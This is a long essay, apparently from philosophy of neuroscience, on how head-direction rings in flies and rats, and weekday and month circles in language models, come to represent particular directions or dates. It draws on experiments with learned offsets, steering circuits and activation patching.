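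Fisher and colleagues tested whether the experience has a lasting effect. Nineteen flies walked on a ball for at least ten minutes with one stripe, then for 20 minutes with a second stripe added opposite the first, and then with one stripe again. The offset was stable during the first period, but with two stripes it kept switching between two values about 180° apart. Often, when a fly made a full turn, its bump crossed the same half of the ring twice and skipped the other half. The view was overriding the turning signals, which should have moved the bump all the way round.

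When the second stripe disappeared, the offset returned to its original value at once in about half of the experiments. In the rest, it either kept switching for several minutes or settled immediately on a new value, even though the scene was the same as at the start.

Recordings from single neurons suggest why. Fisher and colleagues measured how 22 compass neurons responded to a flashed bar before and after the flies spent 12 minutes with two stripes, and compared them with 17 neurons from flies that saw only one stripe. Four of the 22 changed more than any of the 17. Neurons whose activity had varied strongly with heading during the training changed most, while those that had hardly responded to heading kept their old visual input. The rule predicts this, because a pairing can change only when the view coincides with activity on the ring. No one stimulated the neurons in this experiment,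 which makes it less likely that the results of the laser experiments arose only because the artificial bump was somewhat stronger than a natural one.

Kim and colleagues found a weaker effect after only five minutes with two stripes. Across 19 cases from ten flies, the offset later shifted by close to 180° in 3. In the other 16, the ring was briefly unstable when the single stripe returned, as if two offsets were competing, and then settled on one.

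The problem comes from the symmetry of the whole scene, so repeated objects are harmless if something else distinguishes them. Kim and colleagues used four identical horizontal bars, evenly spaced around the fly. The bump could track the scene reliably when the bars were at different heights, but not when all four were at the same height. Dan, Hulse and colleagues, in *Flexible control of behavioral variability mediated by an internal representation*, used a scene of four quadrants with bars that were alternately low and high, which looks the same after half a turn. In most flies the bump jumped between two offsets 180° apart. The jumps were rarest where the bump spent most of its time and most common on the opposite side of the ring.

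A symmetrical scene therefore still limits the possible offsets. A fly between two identical stripes can use the view to rule out all but two. It can't tell those two apart by sight, but for a while it can choose between them using its turning signals and its memory of where the bump has just been.

### A history that could have gone differently

These experiments support accounts on which what a state represents depends on its history. The mice's drift back towards their original offset showed that something from the earlier pairing had been stored. In flies, it is stored in the connections from the ring neurons, which give a physical reason to say that a bump that has drifted in the dark is in the wrong place. A fly seeing a stripe for the first time has not yet learned such connections, so it is unclear whether its bump can be wrong, just as it was unclear for the bats on their first night.

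The fly's history could have produced any other offset, but what each ring position represents is still determinate. The English word "dog" could have meant cat, but given the history of English it doesn't. Position B can correspond to facing the stripe in one fly and facing away from it in another, and both can be right. But the two flies may differ only in the connections they have learned from vision.

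It is harder to say which part of the history matters. A causal theorist would do better to tie content to the stored connections, however they formed, than to how often a bump position and a view have occurred together. Frequency does not easily explain the last experiment by Plitt and colleagues. The compass neurons at the chosen position were silent while the fly learned, so that bump position and the view did not occur together in the new arrangement, yet afterwards the view held the bump there. Stored connections also account for the flies that Kim and colleagues trained, whose new offset came from a laser and not from anything the flies did.

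These connections could tie the ring to direction relative to the stripe or to direction in the surrounding world. A fly in these experiments could turn towards the stripes but never get closer to them, so its own travel could not make the two directions differ, as it could outdoors. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the ring tracks the angle to an object without correcting for the fly's movement past it, so a nearby twig would be as poor a reference for the fly as a single boulder would be for the bats. Their simulations suggest that learning is too slow for the ring to attach to nearby objects, and that it attaches to distant ones instead. Fisher and colleagues note that the ring neurons they studied respond best to isolated bright objects and seem suited to the Sun, which is distant enough to avoid this problem. If so, a causal theorist and someone who thinks the ring represents directions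 in the world would rarely disagree about a wild fly over a short journey.

The learning rule poses a problem for use-based theorists because it does not depend on success. Kim and colleagues did not reward the fly for having a particular offset in any of their pairing experiments, and the rule would strengthen a useless pairing as readily as a useful one. A use-based theorist can reply that natural selection presumably favoured the rule because a steady compass helps flies get around. Selection would then explain why a fly has a stable offset at all, and the fly's experience would explain which offset it has.

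The flies that came out of the two-stripe scene with a new, stable offset are an odd case for this reply. Their learning rule had worked properly, and the new offset worked as well for a compass as the old one. On the relations-only view, each sudden 180° jump along the way was an error, but nothing is wrong once the offset has settled. A use-based theorist can call the new offset mistaken only if some other part of the fly's brain still relies on the old one, for example by storing a direction of travel as a position on the ring.

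## Whether steering depends on the offset

To keep to a course, an animal has to store its goal direction and compare its heading with that goal. If it stores the goal as a position on the ring, that position has the same offset as the bump, so the offset cancels when the brain subtracts one from the other.

### Why the offset cancels

Suppose a fly is heading at 40°, measured clockwise from north, and its goal lies at 100°, so it has to turn 60° to the right. With an offset of 0°, its bump is at 40° and it stores its goal at 100° on the ring. With an offset of 130°, its bump is at 170° and it stores its goal at 230°. The difference is 60° both times, and would be 60° with any other offset:

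(goal + offset) − (heading + offset) = goal − heading

The cancellation fails if the offset changes after the fly has stored its goal. Suppose the fly stores a goal at 100° while its offset is 0°, and the offset then shifts to 130°. At a heading of 40° the bump is now at 170°, but the stored goal is still at 100°. The difference is 100° − 170° = −70°, so the fly turns 70° to the left and walks at 330°.

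| Offset when storing the goal | Offset when steering | Stored goal | Bump at a heading of 40° | Turn | Final heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 100° | 40° | 60° right | 100° |
| 130° | 130° | 230° | 170° | 60° right | 100° |
| 0° | 130° | 100° | 170° | 70° left | 330° |

The fly stops turning when its bump reaches the stored position, which gives

final heading = goal + offset when storing − offset when steering (mod 360°)

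How far off course a fly ends up depends only on how much its offset changes. A fly whose offset goes from 200° to 330° ends up just as far off course as one whose offset goes from 0° to 130°.

### Flies that hold a course

*A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal* (Green, Vijayan and colleagues, 2019) tested whether flies steer by such a comparison. The flies walked on a ball, with one bright vertical bar as a landmark. They walked straight for long stretches, each at its own angle to the bar. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes a fly that starts with the bar 45° to its right and keeps it there for tens of minutes, sometimes for over an hour. When the experimenters made the bar jump sideways, the fly slowed down and turned until the bar was back at its old angle. Larger jumps produced stronger turns.

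A fly could do all this without a compass by keeping the bar at one place in its field of view. The experimenters therefore moved the bump itself by stimulating the fly's compass neurons. The flies again slowed down, and they turned by an angle that matched how far the bump had moved, which brought the bump back towards its earlier position.

Use-based accounts depend on a result like this one, but it is also consistent with the relations-only view, because an artificially moved bump registers a turn that the fly never made. The experiment shows that flies steer by the ring, but it doesn't settle whether any position on the ring stands for a particular direction.

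Flies can also steer without the compass. When researchers silence the compass neurons, flies stop holding arbitrary angles to an artificial sun and head towards it instead. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes a steering neuron that combines goal signals from the compass system with signals from smell and temperature, so a fly can turn towards a smell without comparing two positions on a ring.

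### The cells that take the difference

Green and colleagues had not found where the fly keeps its goal. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, identified cells that signal it, called FC2 cells, in the neighbouring fan-shaped body. These cells have their own bump. While a fly walks straight towards its goal, the FC2 bump and the compass bump both stay still, so they are hard to tell apart. The researchers separated them by making the bar jump 90° and holding it there for two seconds. On trials in which the fly afterwards turned back to its old course, and so had evidently kept its goal, the compass bump moved by about 90° and the FC2 bump on average did not move.

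They then used a laser to place the FC2 bump at one of two sites, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The 16 flies they tested tended to settle on a steady heading for each site, and the headings for the two sites differed by 166° on average, close to the expected half turn. But for the same site, different flies headed in different directions relative to the bar. The cancellation argument predicts this, because each fly turns until its compass bump lines up with the artificial goal, and the heading at which they line up depends on the fly's own offset.

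The value of the offset also matters in the laser experiment. A goal that the fly stores for itself already includes its offset, but the experimenters' goal did not. To send a particular fly straight towards the bar, they would have had to measure its offset first. Similarly, if flies inherited a goal as a position on the ring but each learned its own offset, siblings would set off in different directions.

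A third cell type, PFL3, compares the two bumps. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) models the comparison as follows.

1. There are two populations of PFL3 cells. Activity in one turns the fly to the right, and activity in the other turns it to the left.
2. Each population receives a copy of the compass bump. The right-turning population's copy is shifted 67.5° clockwise, and the left-turning population's copy is shifted 67.5° anticlockwise.
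3. Both populations add the same goal signal to their copy.
4. The population whose copy lies closer to the goal is more active overall, and the fly turns to that side.

For the fly heading at 40° with an offset of 0°, the two copies are at 107.5° and 332.5°. The goal is at 100°, so the right-turning copy is 7.5° away and the left-turning copy is 127.5° away. If we treat the signals as arrows of length 1, the sum of two arrows has a length of 2 cos(angle between them ÷ 2). This is about 2.0 for the right-turning population and 0.9 for the left-turning population, so the fly turns right. An offset of 130° moves the copies to 237.5° and 102.5° and the goal to 230°. The distances are still 7.5° and 127.5°, so the turning signal is the same.

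Mussells Pires and colleagues give a formula for the firing rate of a single PFL3 cell:

f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

H is the heading, G is the goal, H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal that excite the cell most, and d sets how strongly the goal counts. The function f turns the combined input into a firing rate. It must be curved, because with a straight line the cosines would cancel when summed over the ring and the two sides would always be equal. In simulations with the wiring of the fly's 24 PFL3 cells, the heading at which the two sides balance matched the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.06° across all goal directions. The circuit therefore barely favors any direction, even with so few cells.

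Recordings support the model. In 23 flies, Westeinde and colleagues found that the difference in activity between the two sides varied with the angle between the fly's heading and its goal, and that it predicted how fast the fly turned. Mussells Pires and colleagues activated one side artificially, and the flies turned to that side on 92% of trials. In most of these recordings, the researchers had to infer a fly's goal from its average heading. The FC2 experiment avoids that weakness because the experimenters chose the goal position.

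When the fly faces directly away from its goal, both copies are equally far from the goal, so comparing them would give no turning signal. Yet flies turn fast in that position. Westeinde and colleagues attribute this to another group of cells, PFL2, which receive a copy of the bump shifted by 180° and speed up turning in either direction. These cells also respond to the angle between heading and goal, so the offset cancels for them too.

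### When the offset shifts under a stored goal

In the four-quadrant scene that Dan and colleagues used, the bump tended to jump by 180°, so the scene tests what happens when the offset changes after a fly has stored a goal. A fly steering by what it sees should treat the two matching views alike, while a fly steering by a stored heading with a steady compass should favour a single direction. The flies' behaviour fell between these predictions. They held their course longest at two headings 180° apart and tended to turn back towards both, but more so for one than for the other. A simulated fly with a single stored goal and a compass that sometimes jumped produced the same uneven pattern.

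The formula for the final heading implies the same result, since a 180° jump in the offset shifts the direction the fly settles in by 180°. The evidence is indirect, though, because it relies on a model to connect the flies' behaviour with the bump's jumps.

During training, the fly received heat on its abdomen whenever it faced either of two opposite quadrants. If its offset had jumped by half a turn, it would have faced the other safe quadrant instead and avoided the heat just as well. So if success fixes content, this task narrows what each position on the ring represents to two opposite directions, but does not fix which one.

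Westeinde and colleagues suggest that an animal could cope with a drifting offset if the process that first stored the goal kept updating it. The goal would then move round the ring with the drift, and the turning signal would stay correct. Steering requires only that the bump and the goal have the same offset when they are compared, so the offset would not have to be constant.

But updating the goal requires information from outside the ring. A fly that can see a landmark near its goal can store the goal again at the current offset. In the dark, the activity on the ring is the same whether the bump has drifted by 20° or followed a real turn of 20°. If the goal moved whenever the bump did, it would also follow real turns, and the fly would no longer have a course to return to. Without a landmark, the fly has to rely on the offset staying the same.

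### Whether rats follow their head-direction cells

Most of the evidence in mammals comes from recording head-direction cells while an animal makes a choice and checking whether the cells' preferred directions shift together with the choice. Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019) review these studies in *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior* and conclude that the cells predict behaviour in some tasks but not in others.

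Dudchenko and Taube (1997) taught rats to find a reward on one arm of a maze whose arms radiate from a central platform. A black curtain surrounded the maze, with a white curtain on one side as the only landmark. When the experimenters moved the white curtain by 90° or 180°, the cells' preferred directions and the rats' choice of arm usually both moved with it. We would expect this if the rats steered by the ring, but also if the curtain controlled the cells and the choices separately.

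In Golob (2001), *On the behavioral significance of head direction cells*, rats learned to find water in one corner of a square box with a card on one wall. When the experimenters moved them to a rectangular box with the same card, the rats chose the correct corner 78% of the time, even though the preferred directions of their head-direction cells had shifted in 92% of these tests. Golob concludes that the cells were not consistently guiding the rats' behaviour in these tasks.

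The cancellation argument suggests that the rat could also have chosen correctly while using its ring every time. The card was there when the rat chose. If the rat remembered the corner by its position relative to the card, then after entering the box it could have worked out where that corner lay on the ring at the new offset. The goal and the bump would then have shared that offset. A rat that ignored its ring and used only the card would have made the same choices. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to shift the cells after the rat has set its goal and before it acts.

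Homing tasks come close to this. Valerio and Taube blindfolded rats and let them leave a refuge at the edge of a large circular arena, find food and carry it back. The further the preferred directions of a rat's cells had shifted during the search from those in the refuge, the further off course it went on the way home. Because of the blindfold, the rat could not look around and store the direction of home again. Van der Meer and colleagues let rats fetch food from the middle of a platform, and in some trials slowly turned the platform by 90° before releasing them for the return. The rats' homeward direction shifted to match, and in the animals with recorded cells, changes in preferred direction correlated with the choice of nest. Butler and colleagues intervened more directly by switching off a brain region that feeds the head-direction circuit while the rats were homing. The resulting errors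 correlated with the drift in the cells' preferred directions, but the researchers had measured that drift separately, so the causal evidence is less direct than in the fly.

Dudchenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to the available cues. Homing experiments usually remove the landmarks, so the animal has to depend on cells driven by its own turns. Choosing between corners may depend on other cells that respond more to what the rat sees. This is compatible with the cancellation explanation, since a visible card could both drive those other cells and let the rat store its goal again.

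Neither explanation covers every case. Muir and Taube tested rats on a maze with several routes, one of which led directly to the reward. The cells stayed aligned with the start of the maze while the rats' choices varied from trial to trial. Weiss and colleagues disoriented rats in a rectangular box and found that the cells could be stable over blocks of trials while the rats went to different corners. A steady ring therefore does not guarantee a correct choice. However, the rats in Weiss and colleagues' study became more accurate the longer their cells had kept the same preferred directions, which fits the idea that a goal is useful only while the offset stays the same.

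Damage to the head-direction system often does less harm than expected. In *Lesions within the head direction system reduce retrosplenial c-fos expression*, Vann (2018) damaged rats' lateral mammillary nuclei, an early stage of the head-direction circuit, and tested whether the rats could remember which of eight maze arms they had already visited. They did as well as healthy rats, even when she rotated the maze halfway through or tested them in the dark. Dudchenko and colleagues note that such tasks can be solved in more than one way, and that damage to one region may spare the direction signal in others. The second explanation is less convincing here, because they also report that the signal probably originates in the connections between these nuclei and the preceding region in the circuit. More likely, the rats did not need the direction signal for this task. Damage to that preceding region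 does impair homing, though the animals still do better than chance.

### Reaching a particular place

The fly's steering circuit supports the relations-only view more directly than anything else so far. It computes a turn from two positions on the ring, and rotating both positions together would not change the turn, so neither has to stand for a fixed direction such as east. But unless the animal updates its goal, the offset has to stay the same until the animal uses that goal. For the rat at the wrong wall, the offset had changed.

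A use-based theorist can reply that a rat needs to reach its nest, not just turn until two bumps line up. In the third row of the table, the steering circuit worked perfectly and the fly still walked in the wrong direction. Once an animal has stored its nest at 100° on the ring, only one offset will take it there, so on this view success settles which direction each position represents. The relations-only theorist will answer, correctly, that moving the stored goal and the offset together would not affect the journey. But the animal has already stored its goal at one position, and a theory of content has to explain why that animal, with that memory, goes the wrong way.

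How far the reply applies depends on the task. Mussells Pires and colleagues mention dung beetles, which pick an arbitrary direction to roll their dung balls. If a beetle only has to get away from the dung heap in a straight line, any direction will do as long as the beetle keeps to it. The offset between ring positions and directions must then stay constant, but any constant offset will work. The same may have been true for the flies that held a steady angle to the bar.

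In another of their experiments, they blew air at a fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar, and the fly turned to face the wind. They then switched off the air and made the bar jump by 180°. The fly typically turned back to where the wind had come from, and some flies learned all six of the wind directions tested. Flies with silenced compass neurons still faced the wind while it was blowing but did not return to its direction afterwards. The wind sets a definite direction for the fly to get right, and the use-based theorist can say that the bump represents it. The relations-only theorist can again appeal to a past event, but then the wind is the anchor, as the food was for the rat.

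Both sides agree on which journeys go wrong. If the offset has shifted since the animal stored its goal, it is less clear whether the error is in the bump's position or in the stored goal, because correcting either one would put the animal back on course. If the animal has stored many goals under the old offset, correcting the bump is simpler, because one change makes all of them usable again.

Whether a rat corrects its ring after an error seems to depend on the size of the error. Neuroscience News' *Researchers explore how the brain perceives direction and location* reports Taube's account of the homing study with blindfolded rats. After a small error, the cells went back to their original preferred directions, so the rat kept its old memories and corrected the ring. After a large error, the preferred directions shifted permanently, and Taube thinks the rat built a new map of its surroundings.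 A use-based theorist could say that the ring was wrong when the error was small, but that its positions came to represent different directions when the error was large.

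## Weekday and month circles in language models and how symmetrical they are

Rings also appear in large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through a series of layers, which mix in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer, called an activation, often has thousands of numbers. We can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where similar activations lie close together.

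Each point on a weekday circle is a possible activation of the model, not a cell. When the model processes "Monday", its activation lands near one of seven places on the circle.

### How researchers found the circles

Many researchers had assumed that a model stores each concept along a single direction, so that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for exceptions in two openly available models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Days of the week are a likely exception, because a straight line cannot place all seven days next to both the day before and the day after.

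Researchers searched the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate, simpler network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped the dictionary's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the points along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, one group gave the weekdays in a circle, in calendar order. A second group gave the months, and a third gave the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had weekday and month circles.

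The researchers first picked out these groups by eye. They then scored all 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how hard their points are to split into one-dimensional parts, and the weekday group ranked 9th and the month group 28th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of variation. The first direction set how far a point lay from the centre, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat circle.

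Circles also appeared when Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B processed calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues fitted a "circular probe", a formula that turns an activation into a position on a circle. They set the target positions by spacing the days evenly from a starting point they chose. If they had shifted every target by 100°, a probe rotated by 100° would have fitted equally well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the days form a ring in calendar order, but it doesn't show that Monday belongs at any particular angle.

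### From word counts to a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the month circle to how often words occur near each other. They counted how often each pair of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. For two months, the weighted count depends mainly on how many months apart they are. For example, January and February occur together about as often as November and December.

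Some words are much commoner than others, so the researchers compare each count with what chance would give:

score = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. A pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance scores 0, and a pair that occurs together three times that often scores 1.

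Programs older and simpler than language models learn a single embedding for each word from these counts alone. To a good approximation, multiplying two words' embeddings number by number and adding up the results gives the pair's score. This makes it possible to calculate the embeddings directly from a table of scores. The four seasons are enough to show how a circle arises.

1. Suppose the name of a season occurs near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near a neighbouring season 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season exactly as often. The scores are 1, 0.4 and 0.

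| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

2. Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix. A table has this form whenever its entries depend only on the interval round a cycle.

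3. Next, we look for patterns of four numbers that the table merely rescales. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it into the spring row gives 1×1 + 0.4×0 + 0×(−1) + 0.4×0 = 1, and the four rows together give (1, 0, −1, 0) again, so its strength is 1. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has a strength of 1. These two are a cosine wave and a sine wave with one cycle a year. The other two patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), with a strength of 1.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with a strength of 0.2.

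4. The patterns supply the coordinates of the embeddings, once we shrink each one to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its strength. We can ignore (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives every season the same number. The two strongest patterns left put spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). These are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

Every circulant matrix breaks down into waves like these, whatever numbers it contains. The numbers settle only how strong each wave is. In the Wikipedia counts, the scores fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. If m is the number of the month, its first two coordinates are

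radius × (cos 30°m, sin 30°m)

so the months sit on a circle in calendar order. The next pair of waves has two cycles a year and gives a second circle, on which neighbouring months are 60° apart. Plotting a coordinate from the second circle along with the first bends the ring into a saddle, like a Pringle crisp. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates followed curves of the same kind.

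Their proof covers only the simple embeddings. They found the months arranged in the same way in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but the theory does not derive that result. They measured the counts for months and historical years but not for weekdays, so the explanation extends to weekdays only by analogy.

### Deleting the month pairs

The month circle doesn't come only from counts of month names near other month names. Karkada and colleagues changed the score of every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared near one another only as often as chance predicts, and calculated embeddings of 1,000 numbers each for the whole vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and multiplying their embeddings together gave values very close to the deleted scores.

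The researchers attribute this to other words that vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". Two months that appear near such words at similar rates end up with similar embeddings, even if the months never occur together. An embedding of 1,000 numbers can't store the scores of 25,000 words separately, so it keeps the patterns that many words share, such as the time of year.

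In their mathematical model of this effect, each seasonal word has a peak time of year and becomes rarer away from it. How often two words occur together depends only on how far apart their peaks are, so the co-occurrence matrix is again circulant. The circular pattern grows stronger in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries of the matrix, however large the vocabulary, so its effect becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows.

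A smaller test used the twelve months and only ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs deleted, and the months still came out in order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order. This comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers chose the seasonal words with a score that already used the months' calendar order. The whole-vocabulary test does not have this weakness.

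### Why the rotation stays open

Moving every season on by one place, so that spring becomes summer and winter becomes spring, leaves all sixteen entries in the table of seasons unchanged. So if someone erased the names, nobody could work out which row had been spring.

The waves have the same freedom, because the cosine and sine patterns have equal strength and any mixture of them works too. For example, 0.87 times the first plus 0.5 times the second gives (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5), which the table also rescales by 1. Using this mixture and the pattern at right angles to it as coordinates turns the circle by 30° without changing any of the scores. Karkada and colleagues therefore state their theorem only up to such turns. Two programs that learn from the same text could end up with circles turned to different angles, much as two flies can have different offsets, and their embeddings would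 match the counts equally well.

Storan and colleagues derive the month circle from group theory. They treat the months as a torsor, a set without a built-in zero, and prove that the choice of base month does not affect the embeddings because it does not change the table of scores.

The derivation requires the counts to depend only on the intervals between months. If they do, every rotation of the months fits the counts equally well, so the symmetry that produces the circle also leaves its rotation open. To the extent that this theory explains the circle, we can't tell from its shape which point stands for January.

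Counts of how often words appear near each other constrain the weekday and month circles even less than the wiring constrains the head-direction ring. The counts don't record whether "March" comes before or after "April", so a mirror image of the circle fits them as well as the original. There are therefore 24 equally good ways to pair twelve points with the months, and 14 ways to pair seven points with the days of the week. In the animal, turning signals from the balance organs rule out the mirror images. A language model might be able to rule them out from word order, if people write "March and April" more often than "April and March".

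Adding seasonal words does not necessarily break the symmetry. In the model of Karkada and colleagues, the peaks of these words are spread evenly round the year, so "ski" and "beach" can rotate along with the months, just as two head-direction rings joined by fixed connections can rotate together. Real seasonal words are probably spread less evenly, and many have links to words with no season. These differences could break the symmetry, as the ninth cell did for the eight-cell ring, but only if something already ties the word "ski" to skiing.

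### How uneven the real circles are

Real text is not perfectly symmetrical. Storan and colleagues measured how far months depart from symmetry in text8, a collection of 17 million words from Wikipedia. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives the angles between neighbouring weekdays in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measurement | With exact symmetry | Measured |
|---|---|---|
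| Share of the variation in month scores that the interval explains (R²) | 1 | 0.87 |
| Strengths of the two once-a-year waves | equal | 2.17 and 1.59 |
| Strengths of the two twice-a-year waves | equal | 0.88 and 0.76 |
| Median step between months, first circle | 30° | 31° |
| Median step between months, second circle | 60° | 66° |
| Steps between neighbouring weekdays | 51.4° | 44.3° to 59.8° |

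The interval between two months therefore predicts most of their score. Some of the remaining 13% must be noise, since each month's name occurs only about 3,000 times in text8. The rest could reflect real differences between months.

The once-a-year waves have unequal strengths, which stretches the circle into an ellipse. The coordinates depend on the square roots of these strengths, so the ellipse is about 17% longer than it is wide. The stretching fixes the direction of the long axis, so we can no longer turn the circle freely. But an ellipse looks the same after half a turn, which swaps January with July, so the stretching alone still leaves at least two possible rotations, as the corridor did for the rat.

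Storan and colleagues also compared each month's measured position with the position their theory predicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction, the months averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names. Because the theory doesn't predict the circle's rotation, they first rotated the predictions, and flipped them if necessary, to fit the data as closely as possible. The 0.96 therefore supports the predicted order and spacing of the months, but it would have been just as high if the circle had been turned by any other angle.

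The largest irregularity comes from "May", which is also a verb and occurred 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as any other month. Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 cases near a number or another month's name. Without this filter, the average agreement was 0.90. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they looked for the plane of the circle in their word embeddings.

Language models can use context to tell the month May from the verb "may". When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the bare names of the months, May was out of place in every layer. When they put each name into the sentence "The month of the year is …", the distortion faded as the activations passed through the layers. Context can therefore make the circle more symmetrical, which removes an irregularity that could have helped to identify May's point.

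### Whether an irregularity could single out January or Monday

If the seven gaps in the weekday circle all differ, an observer could use them to tell the points apart. But these differences help to pair points with days only if the days differ in some matching way. The same is true of the uneven peak rates of head-direction cells.

The days are all equally long, so the real week is evenly spaced, and all seven rotations of the model's uneven circle fit it equally badly. The months differ slightly in length. Measured from the middle of one month to the middle of the next, the steps around a 365-day year range from 29.1° to 30.6°, and differences that small would be easy to miss among the other irregularities in the model's month circle.

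The distortion of May fails for a different reason. It marks one point on the circle very clearly, and anyone who knows English could guess which month it belongs to, but it reflects the spelling of a word rather than the time of year. If the English verb were "june" instead of "may", the distortion would presumably appear at June.

A more promising candidate would be an irregularity that reflects how people live. For example, Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve of historical years at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those events. Someone who knew some history could use the kinks to place the years on an unlabelled curve. The weekend might make the weekday circle irregular in a similar way, for example by drawing Saturday and Sunday closer together than other neighbouring days.

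The first thing to check is whether the irregularities are more than noise. Storan and colleagues ran a similar check on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, using half of the chorales to predict the embeddings calculated from the other half. Predictions from the raw counts did slightly better than predictions that imposed a musical symmetry on them, so some of the departures from symmetry must have recurred in both halves. The same check on the months would show how much of the unexplained 13% is real.

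We could directly test whether structure alone can identify the days by hiding the day names on one model's circle. We would then try to recover them by comparing its gaps with those on another model's labelled circle. As an invented example, suppose the labelled gaps, starting with Monday to Tuesday, are 44°, 60°, 50°, 53°, 49°, 55° and 49°. The unlabelled gaps, starting with point 1 to point 2, are 51°, 47°, 46°, 58°, 52°, 50° and 56°. We can lay one circle over the other in 14 ways, counting mirror images. The best match makes point 3 Monday, with the gaps differing by 3.1° on average. The second-best match, a mirror image, is almost as good, with an average difference of 3.4°.

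The margin is so narrow that the answer could easily be wrong. A random guess would pick the right arrangement 1 time in 14, so even a correct answer from one pair of models would be weak evidence. The test would need many models, and models trained on much the same text would not be independent trials. Comparing languages in which the name of May is not also a common verb would help with the months.

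What a correct match would show also depends on the source of the labelled circle. If the circle came from another language model, a match would show that texts leave the same irregularities in different models, and those irregularities could all be accidents of vocabulary. A better reference would come from outside language, such as records of how people spend each day of the week. If comparing the gaps with those records identified Monday, the circle's structure would match something about the days themselves, and a structuralist could claim that choosing the rotation required no separate anchor. That claim would still assume that the circle should be compared with the days of the week.

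## Whether language models compute with the circle

The weekday and month circles may be by-products of which words people write near each other, and the model may not use them. On most structural accounts, a correspondence has content only if the system exploits it, so showing that the circles have content requires evidence that a model's answers depend on the match between circle and calendar.

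On Shea's theory, the model's processing would have to respond to relations among the points, such as the angle from Monday's point to Wednesday's. A model would do this if it answered "two days from Monday" by starting at Monday's point and moving two-sevenths of the way round the circle. But it could instead use the seven points as labels and look up each answer in something like a memorised table. The order of the points round the circle would then make no difference, and the points would be an orderly set of detectors, like honeybee dances.

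### Patching and steering

Researchers test whether a model uses part of an activation by changing that part while the model runs and seeing how the answer changes. In patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an activation, or part of one, from the first run into the second. Suppose the first prompt is "Two days from Tuesday is" and the second is "Two days from Monday is". If copying the activation for "Tuesday" into the second run changes the answer from Wednesday to Thursday, the model used the day encoded in the copied activation.

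Steering needs only one prompt. The researchers move an activation in a chosen direction, for example from Monday's point towards Tuesday's, and can stop partway.

The results of both methods depend on the layer and token. A model answers a calendar question after the last token, so at some layer it has to copy the day to that token. Beyond that layer, changing the activation for "Monday" has no effect on the answer.

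### Changing the day in the question

Engels and colleagues tested three models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", using every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. Its activations contain both circles, so a model can have a circle and be unable to use it for this task.

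The researchers then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by replacing the position on the circle, for example Monday's with Tuesday's, and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. Only the position on the circle could then indicate the day at that token. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

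This result doesn't depend on the probe's arbitrary rotation. The researchers used the same probe to read and write positions, so the rotation cancels, as the offset does when a fly compares its heading with its goal.

In another test, they moved Mistral's activation to points throughout a disc of twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, not its distance from the centre.

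Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar division between layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering the month in the question worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and steering the last token worked in the last third. Days and clock times showed the same pattern. But they moved the whole activation, so their results show where the model uses the month, not whether it uses the circle.

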